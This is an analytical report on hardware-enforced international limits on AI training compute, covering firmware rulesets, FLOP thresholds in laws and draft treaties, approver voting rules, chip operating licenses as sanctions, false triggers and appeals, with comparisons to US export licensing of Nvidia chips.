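A government cannot change the limit on its own, because the firmware in a guarantee processor rejects any new limit that lacks the other states' signatures. But a state with its own chip factories could start making chips without the mechanism, and nothing inside the existing chips would stop it. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states to keep renegotiating which chips are covered for as long as the agreement lasts. They add that states could deliberately spread chip production across several countries so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone.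 Even now, no single country has the whole supply chain.

### Which chips the limit covers

A legal definition of an AI chip can be imperfect and still work. US export controls define restricted chips by their performance. Aarne and Petrie note that after the October 2023 revision, buyers who had been legally getting around the rules turned to smuggling, which suggests that the definition covered the right chips.

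*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) applies its threshold to groups of chips instead. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. A cluster of three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold.

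A threshold like this covers more owners as hardware gets cheaper. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cites a study in which the cost of the same performance fell by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $84,000 after five years, and many small companies could afford one. States would then have to raise the threshold or supervise far more owners.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because a company that gathered enough of them for a large run would be easy to notice. But they would set a low threshold for registering data center chips. A registry costs little, and it would let states add stricter oversight later if small clusters proved more dangerous than expected.

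### The numbers in laws and draft agreements

| Law or proposal | Total that brings duties or supervision | Total that nobody may exceed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^25 FLOP, on another reading |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
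| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 forbids any training run because of its size. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains. SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define a "frontier model", according to a reader's comment on a post by MIRI, the research institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft.

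The figures for Miotti and colleagues come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who also list 10^25 as a strict limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. But that proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, gives the number only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny.

The strictest ban is set at 10^24 FLOP and the loosest at 10^27, a difference of a factor of 1,000. The example's 30,000 chips would reach the lower limit in 23 hours and the higher one in more than two and a half years. Two of the drafts also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10^19 FLOP per second, which the 30,000 chips exceed, while Aguirre would allow a running model up to 10^20 FLOP per second.

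The totals are not strictly comparable, because the drafts count different things. Scher and colleagues count every computation that adjusts a model's weights. They use the raw number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to shorter numbers. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Nobody could recall those models once their weights had been published, but the limit would prevent large improvements to them.

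Aguirre's cap covers all the computation behind a model's output, including preparing data and running the model. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* extends the count back through any earlier AI models whose output went into the new one, stopping where a human has significantly changed the input. Receipts could help with much of this count, but a chip could not determine whether a human's change was significant.

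### How drafters choose a number

MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. Companies can estimate from small runs how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they cannot tell from this what tasks the model will be able to do. The estimates also hold only if training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late. It instead limits training compute, with 10^24 FLOP as a cautious guess at the threshold. A run of that size would cost around a million dollars. The limit is below the compute used to train two models already in use in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). MIRI set it that low partly to allow for the year or two it expected to pass before an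 agreement took effect.

The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to spare hobbyists. Running at their theoretical peak, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it and 730 days to reach the ban at 10^24. At the useful rate in the example, reaching the ban would take about five years.

Arms control treaties have set fixed limits before, some of them below what states already had. Scher and colleagues mention the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the US and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But developers keep learning to do more with each FLOP, while the destructive power of a kiloton stays the same.

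### Why a fixed number drifts

MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, a developer could match it with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At the two-year mark, the example's data center would need 11 days instead of 96. After a little over four years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough. To keep the same ability out of reach, states that revised the cap every three months would have to lower it by about 24 percent each time.

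The rate is uncertain. Aguirre cites a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in image recognition, while MIRI says newer data on language models suggest a rate much faster than threefold. Progress can also come in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If a similar invention appeared between two revisions, a cap of 10^26 would permit models that previously required 7.2 × 10^26.

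Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari. Experts disagree partly because thresholds serve different purposes. The computation used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so a threshold meant to single out those runs has to rise about fourfold a year, while a cap meant to block a fixed level of ability has to fall to about a third of its level each year. If both started at 10^26 FLOP, the first would be about 12 times the second after one year. States would therefore have to agree on a threshold's purpose before they could agree whether to raise or lower it.

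Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could use broad tests of ability to revise the cap. Suppose a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP matches the scores of an earlier one trained with 6 × 10^25. The panel could take this as evidence that training had become three times as efficient and lower the cap by the same factor. The researchers don't specify which tests to use, and they recommend a large safety margin because current tests are imprecise. The panel would also miss efficiency gains from methods that developers kept secret.

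Scher and colleagues would try to slow the drift by restricting research into better training methods. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before training began. Without such restrictions, they warn, people would eventually be able to train dangerous models on ordinary home computers. Enforcing most of the research ban would require inspectors, interviews and intelligence agencies, since much of the research happens outside large training runs.

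A lower cap is also harder to enforce outside the monitored data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring known chips would still work, at greater cost, because it applies to each chip separately. But more people could break the rule with a small, hidden cluster.

### The case against compute thresholds

Critics argue that better methods will make any fixed compute threshold useless. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same methods also improve the largest runs, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use the stronger models to build defenses against threats that weaker ones make possible. On this view, an agreement has to govern the most advanced models at any given time, but does not have to keep any particular ability out of reach forever.

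This argument is a good defense of rules for the largest runs, such as required tests, but it is less convincing for a hard cap. If nobody may train above 10^26 FLOP, a company with 300,000 chips cannot train a larger model than a company with 30,000, although it can run many more copies. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defenses would always arrive in time, and name biological weapons as a possible case where attack is easier than defense.

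A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate the developer rather than each model, for example once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. Developers would find it harder to avoid this trigger by dividing their work among several smaller models. But a chip cannot measure a company's spending, so some authority would have to identify the companies and then restrict their chips through licenses.

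### How approvers would change the ruleset

The EU has a fairly quick procedure for changing its number. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the threshold without the approval of the full Parliament. If the limit is in firmware, though, a legal decision has no effect until the chips receive and accept new code. Aarne and Petrie describe how this might work:

1. During assembly, the factory stores the public keys of the approvers in each guarantee processor. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states.
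2. The approvers negotiate an update. It contains the new rules and an expiry date, perhaps three months away.
3. Every approver signs the update. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and installs it.
4. A clock in the device tracks the expiry date. If the owner has not installed a newer update by then, the chip locks or falls back to the baseline ruleset.
5. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the old ones.

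The expiry date prevents owners who prefer an old ruleset's limits from keeping it forever. It also forces them to install corrections. Early versions might last only a month, since engineers would still be finding mistakes in the code.

Without expiry dates, owners could prove which version their chips were running, and other states could retaliate against anyone running an old one. But a state could delay a stricter update until its rivals had installed theirs, and it would then be the only one able to break the new rule until it updated too.

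### Five states vote on a lower cap

Suppose the approvers are five states, A to E, and new evidence suggests the cap of 10^26 FLOP is too high. State A would lower it to 10^24, B to 10^25, C to 2 × 10^25 and D to 5 × 10^25. State E sees no reason to change it. Each state will sign any reduction that does not go below its preferred cap.

- If all five must sign, E refuses every reduction and the cap stays at 10^26.
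- If four signatures are enough, A, B, C and D can lower it to 5 × 10^25.
- If three are enough, A, B and C can lower it to 2 × 10^25.

Under unanimity, the state with the highest tolerance for risk decides how strict the rules can become. Aarne and Petrie point out that a larger group of approvers is more likely to include a very tolerant one, and will take longer to agree. But unanimity also makes the rules harder to loosen. If E wanted to raise the cap to 10^27, A could refuse. Because any state can block a change, the initial cap matters a great deal. If states cannot lower it, it will weaken as training methods improve.

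Voting by a large majority avoids this deadlock but exposes the minority to abuse. Four of five states could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in the fifth, or threaten to pass one to make that state share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major power to demand enough votes to block an update alone. A state might accept fewer votes if it could not predict whether it would be in the majority or the minority.

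If an update needs *k* of *n* votes, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If an update needs four of five votes, for example, a single refusal still leaves the four votes required to pass it.

The difference matters when states have unequal votes. Suppose two large states have two votes each, three small states have one each, and an update needs six of the seven votes. Two votes are enough to block the update, so either large state can block it alone, while a small state needs an ally. The printed formula would wrongly imply that every small state has a veto.

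### Hostages and secret extensions

Expiry dates give a veto much more force. If all five states must sign each update and nobody can extend the old one, E can refuse to sign and wait for the expiry date, when every chip in the system locks or falls back to its baseline. E could use that threat to demand major concessions in return for its signature.

This threat is less credible if E's own chips would lock too. But if E has secretly found a way around the mechanism, its chips keep working while everyone else's stop.

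Extensions reduce this danger but create another if any one state can extend the old rules. Suppose all five states publicly agree to lower the cap from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. E then secretly signs a three-month extension of the old ruleset and installs it in one of its data centers. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists, so they keep enforcing the old cap while chips elsewhere enforce the new one. A second extension would give 30,000 chips more than enough time to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

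For five states, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed for an extension | States that must refuse together to let the rules expire | States that could secretly keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to six, one more than the number of states, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. Requiring three signatures protects the system against any two states acting together. With three approvers, a majority rule can protect it against only one state.

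With two approvers, no voting rule gives even that much protection. If one signature is enough to extend the rules, either approver can secretly keep the old ones, and if both must sign, either can let the rules expire. This is a practical problem because the Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft initially consists of only the United States and China, each with a veto.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could attest to which version of the rules they are running and block any return to an older version after an update. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run the old rules on them, unless those chips also needed individual licenses that an authority could withhold. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers and dates everything it signs and would not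 sign two rulesets for the same period. They leave the details to further research, and this second remedy would fail if a state could extract its own key from the device.

They also consider accepting the veto. If AI development could endanger everyone, requiring every major power's continuing consent may be reasonable. This would be easier to accept if the approvers could stop only the chips used for research, so that hospitals and businesses could keep using finished models.

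### Emergency changes

Five governments may need months to agree on a lower threshold, while a new training method can spread in days. Scher and colleagues would let the Director-General of the agreement's technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would last 30 days, and keeping it longer would need the Executive Council's approval.

This power would be difficult to combine with three-month updates. An owner whose current ruleset had two months left could ignore the emergency change until it had lapsed. For the power to work, the approvers would have to use much shorter lifetimes, perhaps a week or two, and every expiry date is another opportunity for someone to block renewal in order to extract concessions. The chips would also have to accept the Director-General's signature alone for a temporary reduction. And since they normally refuse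 to return to older firmware, the emergency update would have to contain the old threshold and the date on which it would apply again.

### Rules that can only loosen

Some owners might accept a limit today but fear what later updates would add, such as a requirement to report their work to a foreign server. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", a system in which the rules can only become more permissive. The simplest version has no expiry dates, so owners install an update only if it gives them something they want.

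In one scenario, a major AI accident might lead states to start with very strict rules. The first chips would refuse all large workloads except those on an approved list, and the approvers would add to the list as they learned what was safe. These chips might at first be installed only in data centers that run approved models, while research either stopped or continued elsewhere under other controls.

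A ratchet's weakness is that training methods improve while the threshold cannot fall. If they improve threefold each year, then four years from now a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. Approvers who wanted a lasting limit equivalent to today's 10^26 would therefore have to start about a hundred times lower. As with the baseline ruleset, they also could not force owners to install a stricter correction. They would have some indirect influence, because newer firmware could stop chips from sharing advanced models with chips that had not been updated.

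A more flexible approach is to restrict what future rulesets can change. For example, the original firmware might reject any later ruleset that set the cap below 10^24 FLOP. That would reassure a state that its rivals could not outvote it and ban small models. But a ruleset is a program that also controls how operations are counted, so a hostile majority could leave the cap at 10^24 and count every operation ten times.

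Aarne and Petrie think broader guarantees are even harder to write. No one has a precise test for whether a rule unfairly disadvantages a particular state. A limit on chips with a certain amount of memory may look neutral even if only one country makes such chips.

### Commitments by a single owner

An owner can make a binding commitment to lock its own chips for a fixed time, even before there is an international ruleset. Rivals can use verification to learn what the chips have done so far, and the lock gives them some information about what the chips will do next. Because the lock expires automatically, the owner has to trust a group of approvers with its data center only for a limited time.

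A commitment's length and its compute limit have to be chosen together. Suppose the owner of the 30,000 chips promises not to exceed 10^26 FLOP in any run for 90 days. If it starts a new run on the first day, the chips can perform only 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the promise would affect only a run that was already under way. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would stop a new run after about ten days, but unless the owner renewed the commitment, it could save the model and continue when the lock expired.

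Locking a threshold for longer gives rivals more assurance, but the threshold may become outdated before the lock ends. Even a well-chosen commitment covers only the chips that carry the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie note that an owner willing to break a rule openly could move the work to other chips. They see more value in a promise that a model's weights will not leave the locked chips, because it would limit what anyone could do with the model elsewhere.

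### Small states, companies and manufacturers

If only major powers are approvers, smaller states have little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them one key to share as a bloc. The bloc would then need its own voting rule. If every member had to agree, one small state could veto a global update. If a majority were enough, some members would have to accept rules they had opposed, much as they would without the key.

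Large companies might also be powerful enough to negotiate a vote. They would bring technical knowledge, but they would be voting on limits for their own training runs. A government could also pressure companies based in its territory to vote its way, which would in effect give it extra votes.

The factory stores the approvers' keys in each chip and could add or replace one, so all sides would have to supervise assembly. The states would also have to decide whether later updates could change the set of keys. If the keys were fixed, a state that joined later would have a say only over new chips, and one lost key would block all further updates if approval had to be unanimous. If updates could change the keys, the existing approvers would decide whom to admit, and a majority might be able to remove a member.

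On current chips the manufacturer has the strongest position, since an H100 accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Aguirre assumes that the company selling the chips would by default also be the "governor" that grants permission to use them. He mentions that several governors could share this power if a chip required signatures from some number of them. The manufacturer could then no longer change the firmware alone, and would have to ask several governments before fixing even an urgent security flaw.

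## Renewing licenses, and withholding them as a sanction

A threshold in a ruleset applies equally to every owner, while a license covers one owner's chips. A chip stops automatically when its license expires, but people decide whether to issue a new one before then.

Petrie, who designed the firmware license, writes that a regulator could withdraw the use of a chip "simply by not re-issuing new licenses", and that regulators could delay licenses more broadly if an advanced AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities. A broad delay would also stop owners who had done nothing wrong from using their chips. Petrie later named domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible decision-makers, but did not choose between them.

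### A penalty without a decision

Suppose the company with 30,000 chips has 30-day licenses. On day 60 of its training run the second license expires, and the authority says only that the application for a third is under review. The chips stop after 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well short of the cap of 10^26. The company has not broken any rule or been accused of breaking one.

A regulator would normally have to find a violation and give reasons that a court could examine before it fined a company. An international body might also have to vote. When a license expires, officials can harm the company more than most fines would by not acting on its renewal application, and the company has no decision to challenge. If renewal needs votes from three of five members, three members can stop the company by abstaining, without proposing a sanction.

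The power to withhold licenses can influence behavior even when nobody uses it. A company that needs a new license every month has a reason to please the authority in matters unrelated to the cap, such as where it builds its next data center. Some designers want this effect between states. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing licenses. They do not expect the blocs to do so regularly, but the threat would help states that had fallen behind in AI negotiate with the leaders, who might agree to slow down or share their technology. Ansari considers such power a political obstacle when one authority holds it, because many states would reject a "single point of geopolitical leverage".

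### Why designers want discretion

According to CNAS, people who might lose a license include, for example, an owner who acquired the chips in violation of an export agreement and a user who refuses legally required verification. The chip's counters would look normal in both cases, as they would for the developer who combined eight permitted models into one system. A regulator who learned of that system could refuse the developer's next license.

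Sometimes the missing fact is the purpose of the work. A trusted third party could supply it, but Aarne and Petrie note that this party would have discretionary power of its own. If the chips act on what a party reports, that party can stop them.

An authority can also act while the states that control the ruleset are still negotiating. If a new training method made the 10^26 cap too high, the authority could refuse licenses for the largest runs at the next expiry date. This is a strong argument for licenses in the early years of an agreement, when the parties will know least about which rules they need. For the same reason, owners will have the least guidance in those years about what the authority may refuse.

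### Who issues the license

CNAS suggested that the license could come from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". Petrie would rather keep manufacturers out of the decision, because a company gets bad publicity when it denies its own customers permission, and it might approve too many licenses. Manufacturers could still deliver the licenses from their existing servers once a regulator had signed them. But a slow delivery has the same effect as a refusal, so owners would need another way to collect their licenses.

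Aarne and Petrie mention that the government of the country where the chip is meant to operate could issue the licenses. Its courts might then review a refusal. In an agreement between rivals, though, this government would be licensing its own companies, and it might not want to stop a run expected to give the country an advantage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for either a national regulator or a treaty body as the issuer. A treaty body would have less reason to favor one country's companies, but its members could still use it against each other.

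Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, might have to sign each license, so that one stolen key would be useless. The number of signatures required also determines who can stop whom, as it does with landmarks and ruleset extensions. If any one of five states can sign, all five must refuse before a chip stops. Aarne and Petrie see this as a protection against abuse, but it also lets a state keep its own company running even if the other four are sure that the company broke the agreement. If all five must sign, any state can stop any company, even over an unrelated trade dispute. If three must sign, no state can do either alone.

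Requiring more signatures also makes an accidental stop more likely. Suppose each state misses one renewal in a hundred because of ordinary, independent delays. A license that needs all five signatures would then be late about one time in 20, compared with one time in 100,000 if three are enough. If all five must sign, a state that wanted to stop a rival's data center could withhold its signature and plausibly blame a slow office. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems for training runs that need several governments' approval.

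An authority can also lose the ability to sign licenses. Petrie warns that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

### Criteria and defaults

Published criteria would let an owner know in advance what to do and notice when the authority departed from them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an authority could decide whether to renew a license based on current risk levels, legal status or compliance with safety protocols. Legal status and compliance work better as published criteria because an owner can document them, but it can do little about the current level of risk, which may depend entirely on what other developers have built.

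The chip accepts a signed license and stops without one, whether or not the authority followed its published criteria. Those criteria therefore restrain the authority only if a court or another body can order it to sign.

The parties must also decide what happens if no official acts. If somebody has to approve every renewal, chips will stop when the office is deadlocked or understaffed. Alternatively, licenses could renew automatically unless somebody objects. One of Petrie's designs would make automatic renewal easy. A chip sends a request each time it starts, and if the regulator has approved that chip in advance, the reply can be signed immediately with the regulator's key. To stop an owner's chips, an official would have to take them off the approved list. The removal would have a date, and the owner could demand an explanation for it.

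With automatic renewal, stolen chips would keep receiving licenses until somebody noticed the theft, and a key that signs requests at all hours is harder to protect than one kept in a safe. Officials could also still withhold licenses by switching off the server, since nothing in the hardware prevents it. But they would find it harder to explain why the server had failed for only one company than to blame a delay on a backlog of applications.

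### How long a license should last

A longer license gives an honest owner more security but also lets a cheating owner keep computing for longer. The table shows how much the 30,000 chips could still compute if the authority decided to stop them just after issuing a license.

| License length | Computation still possible | Share of the cap | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 365 |
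| 7 days | 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7% | 52 |
| 30 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 31% | 12 |
| 90 days | 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 93% | 4 |

These are worst cases. If the authority makes its decision at a random moment, the license will on average have half its time left.

With a one-day license, the authority can stop the company's computing within a day, which is too soon for a serious hearing. If a hearing takes 30 days, the company loses at least 29 days of computing even if it wins. For a company with 30,000 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that loss is about $42 million.

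A 90-day license leaves plenty of time for a hearing. If the authority raises its complaint on day 10, the hearing ends on day 40. But the license remains valid for another 50 days, during which the chips can perform 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP even if the company has lost. A company that started its training run on the day it received the license would be within a week of reaching the cap when the license expired.

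The authority could get some of the benefits of both by issuing short licenses and promising to renew them until a hearing ends. The chips would then stop within a day of an unfavorable ruling. In the example, the company could still perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP during the hearing, so the authority would probably want an exception for emergencies. It would presumably also decide what counted as an emergency. If the license covered only very large runs, the authority could suspend the disputed run during the hearing without stopping the company's other work.

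The length of each license matters less than the total licensed time an owner holds. Ten one-day licenses stored on a chip let it run as long as one ten-day license. Petrie would let regulators choose the number of licenses per chip, to reduce owners' paperwork while still allowing the regulator to halt the chips in an emergency. Daily licenses may not be possible on existing chips because they have so few fuses for recording used licenses.

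### Proving that nobody issued a license

Secrecy about licenses can also help a government cheat. Suppose a state with 35,000 chips reports that 5,000 were lost when a cargo ship sank. Its rivals suspect the chips are in a secret data center, where they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months, but inspectors cannot examine chips they cannot find. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and note that the excuse is plausible only because some chips really are lost.

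Licenses offer a way to settle the question without finding the chips. If the missing chips need licenses and nobody has issued any, they cannot be working, wherever they are. Petrie and colleagues observe that a license is easy to prove, because the license itself is the proof. Proving that no license exists is harder, because the state could publish every license it admits to signing after secretly signing 5,000 more on a disconnected computer and sending them to the secret site on a drive.

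To guard against secretly extended rulesets, Aarne and Petrie suggest a signing device that gives a serial number to everything it signs. The device might also work for licenses. If the 30,000 remaining chips received 30-day licenses for three months, the device would report 90,000 signatures. The state would hand over all 90,000 licenses, and its rivals would check that every serial number was there and that no license named a missing chip.

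This works only if no copy of the key exists outside such devices, which complicates Petrie's advice to keep backups. It also suits the firmware license better than the security blocks, whose licenses do not name a chip. Any licenses stored on the chips before they disappeared would have to run out first.

Requiring every state to sign every license is the signature rule that best solves the missing chips problem. No special device is necessary, because each state knows what it has signed, and a rival that has never signed for the missing chips can be sure that they have no valid license. But the same rule lets any state stop any company by refusing to sign.

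A complete record of licenses could protect owners as well. If a company had received a license every month for two years and then none, the record would show it, which would make an undeclared sanction harder to deny. But the record would also reveal to rivals how many chips each owner was running.

### Export licenses as a comparison

No authority yet issues operating licenses for AI chips, so the closest precedent is the licensing of chip exports. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* describes denying licenses as one way the US Commerce Department pressures foreign companies.

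Until January 2026, BIS, the department's export-control office, normally refused to license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. It then began to decide case by case. Tang and Tran (2026) list the conditions in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and buyers had to disclose who would use the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through a US testing laboratory, which allowed the government to collect a 25 percent tariff, in effect a charge for permission to export.

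Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about a quarter of the request and enough to fill 29 data centers the size of the one in the example. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

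The chips needed Chinese import approval as well as American approval. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips were arriving, but that most of each buyer's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing had made some approvals conditional on purchases of Chinese chips. Either government could hold up a delivery and set its own terms, much as it could if an operating license needed both signatures.

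An authority with discretion can also grant licenses too freely. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. The Defense Department added some of the approved buyers to its list of alleged Chinese military companies only after BIS had cleared their licenses, Inquisitr notes. An agreement that relied on operating licenses would need officials who could resist this kind of pressure, because the chips would run for anyone with a valid license.

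An important difference is that a company refused an export license gets no new chips but can keep using the ones it has, while a company refused an operating license loses the use of chips it has already paid for, possibly in the middle of a run. Switching suppliers for its next order would not solve the problem, since it would have to replace the whole data center.

An approved export is also much harder to take back than an operating license. Tang and Tran expect the H200 conditions to be difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. With an operating license, BIS could reconsider at every renewal, for example after a buyer appeared on the Defense Department's list. CNAS proposed linking the two kinds of license by tying early firmware versions to the terms of an export license. Washington could then enforce those terms after delivery, and a dispute about them could shut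 down a running data center.

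## Correcting false triggers: error rates, appeals and overrides

In a false trigger, the chip restricts an owner who has kept to the agreed limit. This can happen because a part failed, a message went missing or the firmware misclassified the work. An authority can at least consider the case before withholding a license, whereas an automatic trigger may act before anyone has reviewed it. The owner needs a quick way to get the chip running again, but a cheater could use the same method.

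### How a compliant owner could be shut off

| Fault | What the owner experiences | Chips affected at once | What could show the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty meter | The license runs out early | Usually one | Readings from the chip's other meters |
| Fast clock | The license or ruleset expires early | Usually one | Clocks in neighboring chips |
| False tamper alarm | The chip erases its keys or destroys itself | Every chip in the enclosure | An inspection of the enclosure |
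| Lost connection | No new license arrives | A whole data center | Network records |
| Misread workload | The chips refuse a permitted job | Every chip in the job | A rerun of part of the job |
| Slow network in a location check | The chips appear to be too far away | A data center or a region | A repeated measurement or a site visit |
| Update not installed in time | The chips lock or fall back to the baseline ruleset | Every chip that missed the update | A signed statement of the firmware version |
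| Lost signing key | Nobody can issue a valid license | Every chip that relies on the key | Nothing the owner has |

Some defenses against cheating make these faults more likely or more harmful. For the firmware license, Petrie suggests comparing several meters to detect tampering. This deters cheating only if a mismatch brings a penalty, such as losing the remaining allowance, so an honest owner with one unreliable meter could lose days of computing. For the later design with security blocks, Petrie suggests detectors for voltage glitches, the brief disturbances that attackers use to make a circuit skip a check. An ordinary power fault might trigger a detector, which could then reset the block's allowance to zero.

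Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, that locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but a random error in either one would stop the chip.

Tamper sensors involve a similar trade-off. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one of them. But if an enclosure has ten sensors and each gives one false alarm in a million days, the enclosure gives one in 100,000 days. They also note that engineers could probably develop an enclosure for a whole rack faster than one for a single chip. A false alarm in a rack of 72 chips could then destroy all of them, a loss of about $2.2 million if each chip costs $30,000.

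### How often it might happen

Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare but set no target rate. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use, and considered them necessary before regulators rely on the method. The experiments published since then give rates for particular tests, but nobody has measured a complete enforcement system in use.

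If each chip has one false trigger per 100,000 days, the example's 30,000 chips would together have about 0.3 a day, or 29 during the 96-day run. One stopped chip can halt the whole run, because the others have to wait for its results.

Operators of large clusters already deal with far more interruptions than these false triggers would cause. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in 2024, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, some of them planned, or about 54 per 100,000 chip-days. At that rate, 30,000 chips would have an interruption every hour and a half, and false triggers would add only about 2 percent to the total. Operators have also become better at recovering. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97 percent of its time on productive training.

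The damage therefore depends mostly on how long each stop lasts. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers could tolerate a 1 to 2 percent increase in costs in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level political support. If each of the 29 false triggers halted the run for an hour, the run would take 1.3 percent longer. Stops of four hours would make it 5 percent longer, and stops of 16 hours would make it 20 percent longer. Stops of five days would stretch the run to 241 days.

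But the company would not have to wait if the restriction applied only to the faulty chip. It could put in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model while reviewers examined the faulty chip. If each review took five days, the company would have one or two chips out of use at a time, on average.

Faults that stop many chips at once are more dangerous than isolated ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At one false trigger per 100,000 chip-days, reviewers would receive about 200 cases a day. If a faulty firmware update locked 1 percent of the chips, reviewers would receive 202,000 cases at once, about a thousand days' worth. Engineers can learn little about this danger from an average error rate, so they would have to test how the system behaves when a shared part fails.

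With about 6,000 false triggers a month and perhaps one real violation, reviewers would also learn to expect a mistake. They could reasonably approve most cases involving a single chip, since one chip would need thousands of years to reach the cap. A trigger on thousands of chips at once deserves more attention, but it could be either a forbidden run or a software error.

### What the proposals offer

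Two draft treaties contain a procedure for settling disputes, but only between states. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one state can raise a concern about another's compliance. The other must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the first state can take it to the Executive Council. The drafters based this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and say that even five may be too long for AI.

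*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has a looser rule, under which states consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. Under either draft, a company whose chips had been stopped would first have to persuade its government to take up the case. A five-day stop would cost the owner of 30,000 chips $7.2 million at the rent of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

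The technical designs do not specify where an owner can complain about a mistake. Petrie leaves open who decides on licenses, and Koopmanschap and Barten set aside the institutions that would resolve disputes. Aarne and Petrie discuss safeguards such as multiple signatures and the baseline ruleset, but these only limit what an authority can do. Ansari notes that researchers have suggested sharing the power to disable chips among several countries, but have not designed this in detail.

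Letting a chip lock itself and holding a hearing only afterwards might not meet the due-process standard that CSIS finds in the May 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act.

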